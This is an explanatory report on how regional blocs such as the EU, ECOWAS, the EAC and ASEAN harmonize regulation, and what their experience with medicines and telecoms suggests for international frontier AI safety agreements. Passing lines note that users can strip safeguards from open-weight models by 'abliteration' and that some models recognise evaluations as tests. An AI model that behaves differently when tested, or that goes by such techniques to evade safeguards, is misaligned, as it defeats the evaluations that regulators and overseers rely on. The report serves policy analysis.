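# Regional regulatory harmonization as a model for international AI safety agreements

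## Regional blocs, their legal powers and the problem of weak regulatory capacity

In regional regulatory harmonization, neighbouring states make their rules, standards or procedures the same or compatible. They usually do this through a regional bloc, a treaty-based organisation such as the European Union (EU), the African Union (AU), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). Trade was the usual reason for starting, since a company that meets one set of rules instead of fifteen can sell more widely and at lower cost. Poorer regions also harmonize so that states with few scientists, inspectors or laboratories can share the ones they have. This sharing is relevant to AI safety because most governments that might join an international agreement on advanced AI could not examine an advanced model by themselves.

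### What separate national rules cost: the case of tenofovir

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil fumarate on 26 October 2001. The European launch followed on 4 February 2002, according to *Tribute to John C. Martin*, a retrospective on the drug's development. Tenofovir had fewer side effects than other HIV drugs of the time, and Africa had about three quarters of the world's HIV cases. Yet *Coming together to improve access to medicines* (Sillo, Ambali and colleagues, 2020) reports that by early 2006 the manufacturer had registered the drug in only five sub-Saharan countries: Gambia, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia. The company did not apply in South Africa, a fairly large market, until late 2005.

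Much of this delay arose before companies had submitted their applications. A company that wants to sell a medicine must apply to each national regulator separately, and African regulators each had their own requirements and fees, often with no clear timetable. *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?*, a guide from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), identifies three costs that such differences create for a company: finding out what each country requires, adapting production to those requirements, and proving to each administration that it complies. A company that expects small profits from a country may not apply there at all.

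Even when a company did apply, the regulator could be slow. *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* reports a wait of almost three years in Zimbabwe for Truvada, a pill that combines tenofovir with a second HIV drug. Its makers applied in May 2006 and received approval in April 2009. Long delays were common across sub-Saharan Africa. Sillo and colleagues report that medicines were approved there an average of four to seven years after their first regulatory submission, which was usually made in a rich country.

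Regulation was one of several causes, and Sillo and colleagues also list price, treatment policy and procurement. They cite an estimate by the health organisation PATH that two medicines, one for bleeding after childbirth and one for pneumonia in young children, could save more than 23,000 lives in eastern and southern Africa if both reached patients two years sooner. The estimate assumes faster distribution as well as faster registration, so quicker approval alone would presumably save fewer.

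### Why a small regulator cannot review everything

Regulatory capacity is the staff, expertise, money, laboratories and legal powers that a state has for making and applying rules. Small and poor states tend to be short of all five. Even a well-run small state faces a problem, because assessing a medicine takes roughly the same work whether it will serve one million people or three hundred million. Reviewers must read the data on chemistry and manufacturing, animal studies and clinical trials, and each reviewer usually covers only the part they trained in. They then send questions to the company and judge the answers, a committee checks their conclusions, and inspectors may have to visit a factory on another continent.

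The East African Community (EAC), a bloc of eight states, has published unusually good figures on regulatory staffing. Sillo and colleagues found that in 2013 its regulators had on average 3.5 staff per million residents, against 13.2 in the United Kingdom and 29.9 in the United States. The American figure is somewhat inflated because the FDA also regulates food. The absolute number of staff matters more than the ratio. If Burundi, with ten million people, had matched the American ratio, it would have had about 300 staff to do a job for which the FDA had some 10,000.

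*Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities* (Ngum, Ndomondo-Sigonda and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the same regulators again in 2022. *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)* (Mashingia, Aineplan and colleagues, 2025) counted their factory inspectors. Tanzania appears twice below because Zanzibar, a semi-autonomous part of the country, runs its own medicines authority.

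| Regulator | Staff, 2013 | Staff, 2022 | Reviewers, 2022 | Applications, 2022 | Applications per reviewer | Factory inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | 26 | 32 | 4 | 70 | 18 | 2 |
| Kenya | 200 | 170 | 28 | 997 | 36 | 31 |
| Rwanda | 11 | 188 | 15 | 659 | 44 | 12 |
| South Sudan | no figure | 42 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tanzania (mainland) | 270 | 336 | 45 | 858 | 19 | 92 |
| Uganda | 149 | 292 | 33 | 861 | 26 | 37 |
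| Zanzibar | no figure | 150 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

(Sillo and colleagues supply the 2013 column, Ngum and colleagues the four columns for 2022, and Mashingia and colleagues the inspectors. Ngum and colleagues print 23 applications per reviewer for Burundi, but their own totals of 70 and 4 give about 18.)

Rwanda's authority grew from 11 people to 188 in nine years, yet it still had the heaviest load in the region, at 44 applications per reviewer. With about 250 working days a year, a reviewer has less than six days for each application, and a full assessment needs several specialists. Burundi has four reviewers, barely enough to cover each scientific discipline once. The EAC has sent three-person teams to inspect factories as far away as China and Bangladesh, and Burundi's two inspectors could not fill one of those teams.

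Staff numbers alone do not explain the delays. All six authorities that review applications reported a backlog, including Zanzibar's, whose 12 reviewers received ten applications in 2022. Applications there wait 60 to 180 days before assessment starts. On the mainland, where each reviewer has nearly twenty times as many applications, the wait is two to eight weeks. In Kenya it is more than a year. Funding may explain part of the difference, since mainland Tanzania's authority had an annual budget of about $19 million and Zanzibar's had less than $1 million. Management may also play a part, since in 2012 the mainland authority was the only one in the region with international certification for its quality procedures. Donor funding for more reviewers will not automatically make decisions faster or better.

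Some blocs acknowledge in their laws that their members lack regulatory capacity. The preamble to an ECOWAS regulation on veterinary medicines, drawn up after a ministers' meeting in February 2010, states that individual members lack the resources for their own laboratories to check these drugs. Ministers therefore set out to link the region's existing laboratories in a network.

### What the four blocs can legally do

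The four blocs differ greatly in what they can oblige their members to do, and so in how much they can do about these problems.

The EU, with 27 members, has the strongest powers. Article 288 of its consolidated treaty (European Union, 2012) sets out the types of legal act. A regulation applies directly in every member state. A directive binds each state "as to the result to be achieved" but leaves the method to national authorities, who must write it into their own law (transposition). Recommendations and opinions are not binding. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can sue a government in the Court of Justice, which can fine a state that ignores its judgment. Private parties can also enforce EU law. In the 1963 case *Van Gend en Loos*, the court held that the founding treaty could create rights that individuals and companies can claim in national courts. Eco Vanguard's *Sovereignty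 Supranationality and Trade* (2013), an analysis of West African community law, uses this doctrine of direct effect as its standard for assessing ECOWAS.

On paper, ECOWAS also has substantial legal powers. It has had 12 members since Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left in January 2025. ECOWAS says it has moved from conventions and protocols to acts resembling the EU's. The heads of state pass supplementary acts, which bind all members, and the Council of Ministers enacts directives and regulations, of which the regulations apply directly in member states. But national constitutions limit the effect of these acts. Nigeria's, for instance, gives a treaty the force of law only so far as the National Assembly has enacted it. A Nigerian company may therefore be unable to enforce an ECOWAS regulation in court, even though the regulation binds its government. In practice, states must still apply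 ECOWAS acts through their own laws and decisions.

The AU has 55 members and works mainly through treaties. Its assembly adopts a text, which takes effect once enough governments have ratified it and binds only those states. The African Medicines Agency, a continental body for medicines regulation, was created by such a treaty. The AU also issues strategies and model laws. A strategy, such as the one on AI that African ministers endorsed in July 2024, sets goals without creating legal duties. A model law is a template that a parliament may adopt, change or ignore. The regional economic communities, which are the AU's building blocks and include ECOWAS and the EAC, do much of the practical work. Their memberships overlap. Tanzania, for example, belongs to both the EAC and the Southern African Development Community, so its regulators take part in two regional schemes for medicines.

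ASEAN has had 11 members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Its charter bases decisions on consultation and consensus, so one unwilling government can block or weaken a proposal. ASEAN has no legislature that can bind its members and no standing court like the EU's. Member governments do sign binding agreements, especially on trade, which each carries out through national law. For newer subjects, including AI, they have preferred voluntary guides.

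### From exchanging information to deciding together

Regulators use the word harmonization in more than one sense. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, *Good regulatory practices in the regulation of medical products*, uses it to mean making the technical guidelines of several countries uniform. The OECD defines it as the adoption of joint rules by two or more jurisdictions. The wider sense from the start of this section, rules that are the same or compatible, covers both. One example of harmonization in this wider sense is ECOWAS's *Supplementary Act A/SA.4/01/07 on Numbering Plan Management* (2007), under which members follow a common approach to allocating telephone numbers.

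Common rules do not by themselves produce common results. The OECD points out that EU states apply the same directives with noticeably different inspection practices, and that uniform rules may suit some countries badly. Nor does a shared guideline give Burundi a fifth reviewer. For that, regulators have to share work or decisions, and they can do so to very different degrees. From loose to tight, the main forms are these:

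- *Exchange of information.* Regulators tell one another what they know, and each goes on working as before. Through an online system of the World Organisation for Animal Health, 182 countries report outbreaks of animal disease.
- *Convergence.* States voluntarily bring their requirements closer together over time, often by adopting the same international guidelines. A regulator that switches to the Common Technical Document, an international format for medicine applications, moves closer to every other regulator that accepts it.
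- *Reliance.* A regulator gives significant weight to another authority's assessment but takes its own decision and answers for it. Most EAC states accepted a shortened application for a medicine that the FDA had already approved, although their own approval still took 24 months on average.
- *Recognition.* A regulator accepts another's decision as good enough and does not assess the matter again. Every EU state accepts the results of medicines inspections by any other.
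- *Joint assessment.* Several regulators review one application together, usually to agree a recommendation. In the EAC scheme, as *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* describes it, Tanzania's regulator makes the first review and representatives of all the countries then discuss it.
- *Central decision.* One body decides for every member. The European Commission, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency, can authorise a medicine for the whole EU at once.

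The order is rough, because sharing more work does not always mean giving up more authority. Joint assessment takes a great deal of shared work, yet WHO, in its companion guidance on reliance, treats it as work-sharing after which each regulator still decides independently. With recognition, regulators need less daily contact but give up more authority, and according to the same guidance it usually needs binding legal provisions. A government that worries about sovereignty may therefore find joint assessment easier to accept than recognition, even though joint assessment is further along the list.

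A bloc's legal powers limit how far it can harmonize regulation. Where regional decisions are binding, as in the EU, a central body can decide a question for all member states. In ZAZIBONA, a southern African scheme named after its first members, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, the regional outcome is a recommendation that each state takes into account. The EAC's planners considered the central model in 2012 and judged that they could not build it within a five-year grant. They assigned each of the stronger regulators a task to lead and left final decisions to the national authorities, so cooperation depended on trust and goodwill.

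### The question for frontier AI

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. A small number of companies build them, and people in nearly every country use them. Few governments have a body that can test these models, such as an AI safety institute, which evaluates advanced models and studies their risks. A frontier AI safety agreement that includes states with weak regulatory capacity would need a way for those states to take part without repeating technical work done elsewhere. Could methods developed by regional blocs provide one?

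According to the OECD, cooperation between regulators works in areas that rest on settled science and shared methods, such as chemical testing; areas where harm crosses borders, such as pandemics; and areas where states have a strong incentive to cooperate and little to gain from free-riding. Frontier AI fits the second description well. It fits the first much less well, because testers do not yet agree on how to measure many of the dangers. Whether it fits the third depends on the bargain that governments strike.

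Telecoms, medicines and data protection make good comparisons because the blocs have tried to align national rules in all three, and each shares a different difficulty with AI. In telecoms, companies sell equipment in dozens of countries, and regulators have learned to accept tests from one another's laboratories where the technical standards are firm. Medicines are the closest match on expertise, because the manufacturer knows far more about the product than any regulator, produces most of the evidence, and submits it to authorities, only some of which can check it. Data protection resembles AI in how the service reaches people, because a company abroad can handle a resident's personal data over the internet without a local office or any goods for customs officers to stop.

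## What a frontier AI safety agreement would ask of states that build no frontier models

Most published plans for an international agreement on frontier AI regulate the building of models, so they have little to offer countries that only use them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals that researchers and campaigners had made since 2023. Most of these set a threshold for compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and require developers who exceed it to accept special oversight. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and outsiders can detect and measure it because it requires specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. The paper proposes a similar treaty, under which developers above the threshold would undergo audits of their models, information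 security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order them to pause.

A state like Burundi would have little to do under such a treaty, because it has no developer to audit and no safety institute to represent it. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found no safety institutes in Africa. When the review appeared, the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had safety institutes or something similar.

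How much a small state would have to monitor depends on the compute threshold. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil set it at 10²¹ FLOP in their draft treaty, while the campaign group PauseAI chose 10²⁵, the figure the EU uses in its AI Act. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second reaches 10²¹ in about twelve days, but reaching 10²⁵ in the same time takes 10,000 such chips. The lower threshold would require governments to monitor any university with a few good chips, while the higher one would leave most governments with nothing to monitor. Miotti and Wasil's draft would let every party help revise the threshold at a meeting in Geneva at least once a year, but this would not help governments deal with the models their citizens already use.

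### Five tasks for a state without developers

Diplomats, UN officials and African researchers have thought more about these other states. Their proposals and the treaty plans together contain five tasks that a government without a frontier developer could take on.

A state that builds no frontier models could first find out which models are in use on its territory and what their makers know about them. The developers who signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, goes further in the university's *The AI Governance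 Arbitrage*. He proposes making "governance passports", auditable records of how a developer trained, tested and monitored a model, a condition of market access. An official with modest technical training could read such a record, but checking its accuracy would be harder, and nobody would keep one for a modified copy that a stranger has put online.

The government must also *judge a model's risks or obtain someone else's judgement*. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a declaration that a group of leaders signed in September 2026 and the President of the Republic of Finland published, asks governments and regional organisations to give countries in all regions access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". How much work this leaves for a poor state depends on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues report that the researcher Luca Righetti assumes policymakers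 will have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence that it is safe. If the government bears the burden, it needs its own or borrowed testers before it can object to anything. If the developer bears it, the government needs people who can read a safety argument and ask good questions. Medicines reviewers already work this way, and a team of four can do useful work.

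Once a government has reached a view on a model, it may want to *attach conditions to the model or refuse it*. It might require tests in a national language or keep the model out of hospitals. The treaty plans support this task least. In the treaty of Scholefield and colleagues, the network of institutes holds the power to pause a model, and that power applies to the model's development. Marwala's passports would give an importing state some leverage, as would Robert Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify whole jurisdictions. The developers who signed the Paris Call promised mechanisms to shut down models, but only for operations within their own control.

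Governments agree most readily that they should *report and receive warnings of incidents*. Both declarations include this, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants countries to share near misses as well as accidents. It is also the least demanding task for a small state, which needs a contact point, a duty on companies and public bodies to report, and someone with the authority to act on a warning. Poor countries already report outbreaks of animal disease in much the same way. However, the signatories in Paris agreed only on the value of sharing information about serious incidents and on "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

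Finally, a state could *refuse to host developers or computing that evade the rules*. Marwala compares developers who move to laxer jurisdictions with merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to escape a king's tax. Most small states would only have to refrain from hosting them, but this may be the commitment that helps other countries most, since one government with cheap power and no rules could undo the restraint of many. The question is already practical in Africa, where Huawei alone plans to invest $430 million in data centres, as Segun and colleagues note. Inspectors would have an easier task here than with models, because chips pass through customs.

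### How a model differs from a medicine, a telephone or a data transfer

When the maker of tenofovir did not apply to most African regulators, patients there went without the drug. A slow medicines authority also keeps out good products along with bad ones. But people reach a frontier model through a website or an app, so a company that ignores a small country's regulator will usually have users there anyway, and a slow AI authority will not keep its models out.

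A state can tell an importer to hold a shipment of medicines or telephones. Personal data cross borders as easily as models do, but a data protection authority can normally find a company that holds the data and tell it to stop. There may be no such company for open weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model that a developer publishes for anyone to download and run. The developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also remove the safeguards, a risk that the companies in Paris acknowledged, mentioning a technique called abliteration. Governments can order network operators to block a website, which inconveniences most users but stops few determined ones and does not affect copies already saved.

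The second difficulty is that the four blocs have only one sizeable developer of general-purpose models, Mistral AI in the EU. The United States and China belong to none of the blocs, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%. African states also import many of their medicines, but a manufacturer that wants to sell in East Africa has to submit a file and may have to let EAC inspectors into its factory. No AI company has a comparable reason to admit them. The EU can rely on the size of its market, and Okolo and Raji describe how this spreads its rules abroad, which is known as the Brussels effect. Africa's market is smaller than its population suggests, since 37% of people there use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide.

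Regulators would also have less time to assess AI models than medicines. Tenofovir has been the same molecule for a quarter of a century, whereas frontier developers replace their leading models within months. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, think regulators might need to revise even the compute threshold every couple of months. A regulator with a backlog like Kenya's for medicines would be assessing models that their developers had already withdrawn. The tests are also still immature, and some models can recognise them as tests.

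A bad batch of medicine harms the patients who take it, and a faulty transmitter disturbs radio signals nearby, but a pathogen designed with an AI model's help could infect people in countries whose governments had refused the model. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN that he feared loss of control over autonomous systems, misuse to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political and economic disruption. Experts disagree about how likely such events are. If they are possible at all, though, national approval protects a population much less from dangerous AI than from dangerous medicines, and a small state's safety depends heavily on rules in the countries where the developers work. Such a state has a strong reason to want an agreement but very little power to bring one about.

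### The talks in the autumn of 2026

At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Finland and Norway sought support there for their call for control of frontier models. The list of signatories published by the President of the Republic of Finland has leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Kenya and South Africa signed, as did Singapore, the only ASEAN member on the list. No ECOWAS government signed.

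On 26 September Singapore went a step further. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan asked states to explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and institutions and leaves much of the detail for later, as the UN did with climate change. He suggested that a new institution might also be necessary, citing the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as examples. He thought superpower rivalry and the money at stake made it too late to call for a halt, so he asked for rigorous testing before deployment. Any lasting arrangement, he said, must give every state a meaningful stake. Balakrishnan presented the convention as an option, and the Finnish and Norwegian text is similarly tentative. Garekar describes that text as a call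 for binding government oversight, but on institutions it asks UN members only to "explore creating" a body that could set standards and enable verification.

France brought governments and companies together on 9 November for the Paris Call. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed on the day, along with ten companies and four civil society organisations, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' list, published a day later, also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Sierra Leone is the only African signatory. Neither list includes Kenya, South Africa or Singapore, which had supported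 the September call, or any other ASEAN member.

In the Canadian version, the signatories want urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version adds verification, which is welcome, but contains no method for it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth. The wording supports the complaint, since developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories set no deadline and no level of danger at which a company must stop. For a state without testers, the promise to publish evaluation results is probably the most useful part, if the companies and institutes keep it.

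Two weeks later, on 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres called there for a multilateral framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), so he will not see the process through.

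A year is very short by regional standards, since the EAC's planners thought even five years too few for a central medicines authority. A framework could start with much less than an authority. But the United States and China have signed none of these texts, and a framework without them would leave out most of the companies it is meant to restrain.

### What African and Southeast Asian voices want

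Guterres also said in Bridgetown that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Advocates for African countries often start from harms that are already happening. Segun and colleagues, a group of researchers and practitioners mostly from African institutions, list deepfakes in elections, surveillance, lost jobs, scarce computing power and dependence on American and Chinese companies. One of their better-documented cases comes from OpenAI, which banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles about Ghana's presidential election. The case shows an attempt at influence but provides little evidence of whether any voter noticed.

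The African Union's AI strategy has a similar emphasis. Okolo and Raji describe its four groups of risk as environmental damage; system-level problems such as bias and poor data protection; structural problems such as unemployment and unequal access; and threats to African values, including misinformation. The strategy does not list loss of control over a model as a separate concern. Scholefield and colleagues, by contrast, leave the labour market, the environment and global inequality out of their review, reasoning that the treaty proposals do not apply to these issues. The two sides' lists therefore overlap surprisingly little.

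Which list is right depends partly on what counts as evidence. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Over 60% involved robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. The figures come from an OECD monitor that collects news reports, so some of the rise must reflect greater press interest. They support the view that present harms are numerous, but they cannot show how much a government should worry about a catastrophe that has not happened yet. Segun and colleagues themselves accept that the risks of frontier models are universal.

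African governments have done little about either kind of risk. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the states measured had any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Okolo and Raji report that about 13 African countries had introduced a national AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. Segun and colleagues want an African AI safety institute, an early warning system, tests in more than 25 African languages, public education about AI, a policy centred on the rights of the most vulnerable, and a yearly AU forum.

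Some of these would serve a frontier agreement just as well. An institute that tests chatbots for election lies has staff who could read an evaluation of a more dangerous model, and a warning system can carry both kinds of warning. The language tests would also be useful, since a safeguard that holds in English may fail in Hausa, and a tester in Abuja is better placed to find out than one in London. In Bridgetown, Guterres wanted countries to become better able to test whether AI systems run safely in local conditions, according to a Chinese-language report by 谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. In local testing, at least, states with weak regulatory capacity would have something to contribute to the agreement as well as benefit from it.

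Access matters as much as safety to many of these governments. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of graphics processors to provide basic computing power. Southeast Asian officials talk in similar terms. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told a UN meeting in July that countries first need reliable infrastructure, good data and people with the skills to use AI (Teo, 2026, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's intervention at the Global Dialogue*). Singapore is ASEAN's richest member and has its own safety institute, so her views may be a poor guide to those of Laos or Cambodia. Phar and Li (2026) argue in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* that a hotline between Washington and Beijing would manage crises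 between the superpowers but leave Southeast Asia exposed to the damage.

If an agreement imposed duties on states that build no frontier models and offered them only protection against dangers that many of them rank below others, few would probably sign it, and those that did would probably make little effort to carry it out. The agreement would also have to offer them computing power, training and help with present harms. These additions would make it more expensive, and a treaty that covered jobs and elections as well as weapons would take longer to negotiate.

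The methods that regional blocs have used for medicines, telecoms and personal data would help with frontier AI so far as they give good answers to these questions:

| Task or difference | Question for each method |
|---|---|
| Task: know the models | Can a government find out which models people use, and what their makers know about them? |
| Task: judge the risks | Can it get a judgement it has reason to trust without testing the model itself? |
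| Task: set conditions or refuse | Can it make a decision that a foreign company will respect? |
| Task: share warnings | Will it hear about incidents elsewhere, and can it report its own? |
| Task: host no evasion | Will it keep out developers and computing that escape the rules? |
| Difference: no customs post | Does the method work for a website or a downloaded file? |
| Difference: distant developers | Does it reach companies in the United States and China? |
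| Difference: rapid new versions | Does it produce a result within months? |
| Difference: harm without approval | Does it protect a state that never accepted the model? |

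## Common legal texts: binding acts, treaties and model laws

The most direct way to align national rules is to agree on one text and make it law in every state. The blocs have tried this with regulations, directives, treaties, model laws and voluntary guides. These differ mainly in how much each government must still do before an official can enforce the text against a company.

### From a regional text to a national rule

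An EU regulation, which applies directly, needs the fewest steps. The Commission drafts it, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, adopt it. National parliaments don't vote on it, although governments usually still have to appoint an authority to apply it. A directive passes through the same institutions, but each state must then transpose it into national law, commonly within two years, and send that law to the Commission for checking.

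ECOWAS heads of state sign supplementary acts, which become part of the community's treaty. Like a directive, though, a supplementary act usually needs a national law before a regulator can use it.

AU treaties take longer. After the AU Assembly adopts the text, each government signs and then ratifies it, which usually means a vote in parliament. A treaty often needs 15 ratifications to enter into force, and many of the states that ratify it must still pass a law to give it effect at home.

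Countries do not have to ratify a model law or adopt it by a deadline. Officials compare their existing statutes with the template, draft what is missing and repeal what conflicts. *Establishment of the African Medicines Agency* (Ncube, Dube and Ward, 2021) explains that a country can also change the template to suit its constitution and legal system. ASEAN's voluntary guides require no legislation, only endorsement by ministers.

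### What the ECOWAS telecoms acts required

The ECOWAS telecoms acts of 2007 are an example of binding texts among states with few regulators. West African governments were then opening their telephone markets to competition and wanted investors to find similar rules in every country. ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, knew of only two comparable binding frameworks in the world. One was the EU's and the other belonged to the West African Economic and Monetary Union (WAEMU), a group of eight states that share a currency.

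ECOWAS agreed on its telecoms texts quickly. Telecoms ministers proposed them in Abuja on 11 May 2006, the Council of Ministers recommended them in December, and the heads of state signed them on 19 January 2007. ECOWAS's *Supplementary Act A/SA.1/01/07 on the Harmonization of Policies* (2007) sets out the general framework. Five other acts, published with it in ECOWAS (2008), cover interconnection, licensing, numbering, spectrum and universal service.

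Much of the main act concerns the regulator. Each state had to separate it from the telephone companies, including any the state owned, and protect its board members from dismissal except for grave misconduct. States also promised it enough staff and money, preferably from operators' fees, and the power to fine companies. Operators had to give it information on request and could not refuse on grounds of business secrecy, but the regulator had to keep the information confidential.

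For licensing, ECOWAS's *Supplementary Act A/SA.3/01/07* (2007) matched the amount of control to the activity:

- A company needed an individual licence to run a public network or telephone service, or to use radio frequencies or blocks of numbers.
- A private network needed only a general authorisation.
- Internet providers and resellers had to register but could start without waiting for a decision.
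- Anyone could set up an internal network on a single property.

Regulators normally had six weeks to decide on an individual licence. They could take up to four months in justified cases and four months more for a tender.

ECOWAS took these time limits almost word for word from a 1997 EU licensing directive, which the EU had already replaced with a lighter system in 2002. The choice may still have been reasonable, since West Africa in 2007 was opening its markets much as Europe had been ten years earlier.

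Interconnection links one company's network to another's so that their customers can call each other. It matters most to new entrants, because an established operator can shut out a rival by refusing to connect it. ECOWAS's *Supplementary Act A/SA.2/01/07 on Access and Interconnection* (2007) cites a treaty duty for members to provide reliable interconnection with one another. Under the main act, national regulators had to monitor interconnection terms, change unfair ones and settle disputes. If the two companies were in different countries, either could complain to either country's regulator and, if neither regulator acted, to the ECOWAS Commission.

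The regulator assigned spectrum, the radio frequencies that mobile networks use, and checked how companies used it. A state could cap the number of licences only to manage scarce frequencies or phone numbers, and it then had to publish its reasons and hold a public tender. Universal service means affordable basic service everywhere, including places where no company would make a profit. The minister was to propose a universal service policy, the regulator was to carry it out, and operators were to contribute to the cost.

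### How many states carried the acts out

States had two years from publication, until early 2009, to change their laws. They had to send draft measures to the ECOWAS Commission a month in advance, and the Commission could declare the drafts incompatible.

The best count is from a 2017 study by the consultancy Detecon, reported in GSMA's *Digital ECOWAS* (2019). Eight years after the first deadline, six of the 14 member states that Detecon assessed had fully implemented both the 2007 telecoms acts and related acts of 2010. Four had partly implemented them, and three were still working on it. One had equivalent rules, but its parliament had never formally adopted the acts. Because Detecon counted both sets of acts together, somewhat more states may have fully implemented the telecoms acts alone.

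Some of the causes were practical. GSMA names language as an obstacle in Cape Verde and Guinea-Bissau and recommends translating the acts into Portuguese, even though the heads of state had declared the English, French and Portuguese texts equally authentic. Nigeria, Ghana, Niger and Cape Verde had trouble fitting the acts to their existing laws. WAEMU's members had made more progress, probably helped by the telecoms directives WAEMU adopted in 2006.

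Passing the law was only part of the work. The World Bank's *Western Africa Regional Digital Integration Program* (2021) includes scores comparing each country's telecoms regulation with good practice. The scores do not directly measure compliance with the ECOWAS acts, but they cover most of the same subjects.

| Subject (score in %) | Average of 14 states | Benin | Guinea-Bissau | Liberia | Nigeria | Senegal |
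|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for dominant operators exist | 73 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 83 |
| Regulator enforces those rules | 50 | 83 | 0 | 33 | 33 | 17 |
| Operators' standard interconnection terms are available | 43 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spectrum procedures | 79 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 83 |
| Spectrum transparency | 39 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 83 | 17 |
| Independence of the regulator | 36 | 83 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
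| Universal service fund | 42 | 83 | 17 | 17 | 83 | 17 |

Guinea-Bissau scored full marks for its rules on dominant operators but zero for enforcing them. Independence has the lowest average score, although the 2007 act covers it in the most detail. Only Benin and Cape Verde scored above 33% on it. Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Niger and Togo scored lowest, at 17%, although all four are members of WAEMU, the group that had transposed the most.

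Universal service did little better. A separate World Bank assessment of six countries found unused universal service funds, exclusive rights that governments had kept, and rights granted in regional texts that had not been implemented. GSMA, which represents operators and has an interest in lower contributions, complains that funds sometimes go unspent and so amount to a tax on operators. The World Bank agrees with it about the unspent money.

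It is unclear how much the acts improved regulation, because there is no good comparison group. Mauritania left ECOWAS in 2000, so the acts did not bind it. In 2020 it scored 68 out of 100 on an ITU regulatory index, against an average of about 73 for the 14 ECOWAS states in the World Bank's table. That gap is small, and Mauritania is only one country. The ITU and World Bank indices also give conflicting results for other countries. Benin, for example, did very well on the World Bank's index but scored 65 on ITU's.

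The acts are also dated. They provide for periodic review, and WAEMU began coordinating work on a replacement in 2019. TechAfrica News' *ECOWAS Finalizes Framework to Drive Regional Digital Economy* (2025) reported that officials were still meeting in Abuja to settle the draft of a new directive, which ministers had yet to approve. According to Nairametrics' *West Africa could unlock billions of dollars in investments* (2025), the lack of harmonised digital rules was still holding back regional integration.

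### Help with drafting: the HIPSSA project

Many African governments had too few lawyers who knew telecoms well, so regional organisations asked ITU and the European Commission for help. The resulting project, HIPSSA, began in Addis Ababa in December 2008. ITU's *HIPSSA Project* explains that the project had four sub-regional programmes, partly to avoid competition between organisations with overlapping memberships. HIPSSA's experts studied existing rules, then prepared common texts for officials from the region to approve. Southern Africa received model laws on data protection, electronic transactions and cybercrime, and Central Africa received similar texts. In West Africa, HIPSSA's work on submarine cables contributed to an ECOWAS regulation on access to them.

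After a region had approved its texts, governments could ask for experts to help turn them into national law. ITU's *Rappel pour pouvoir bénéficier d'une assistance technique dans le pays* (2012) is a letter reminding ministers to apply before the project closed.

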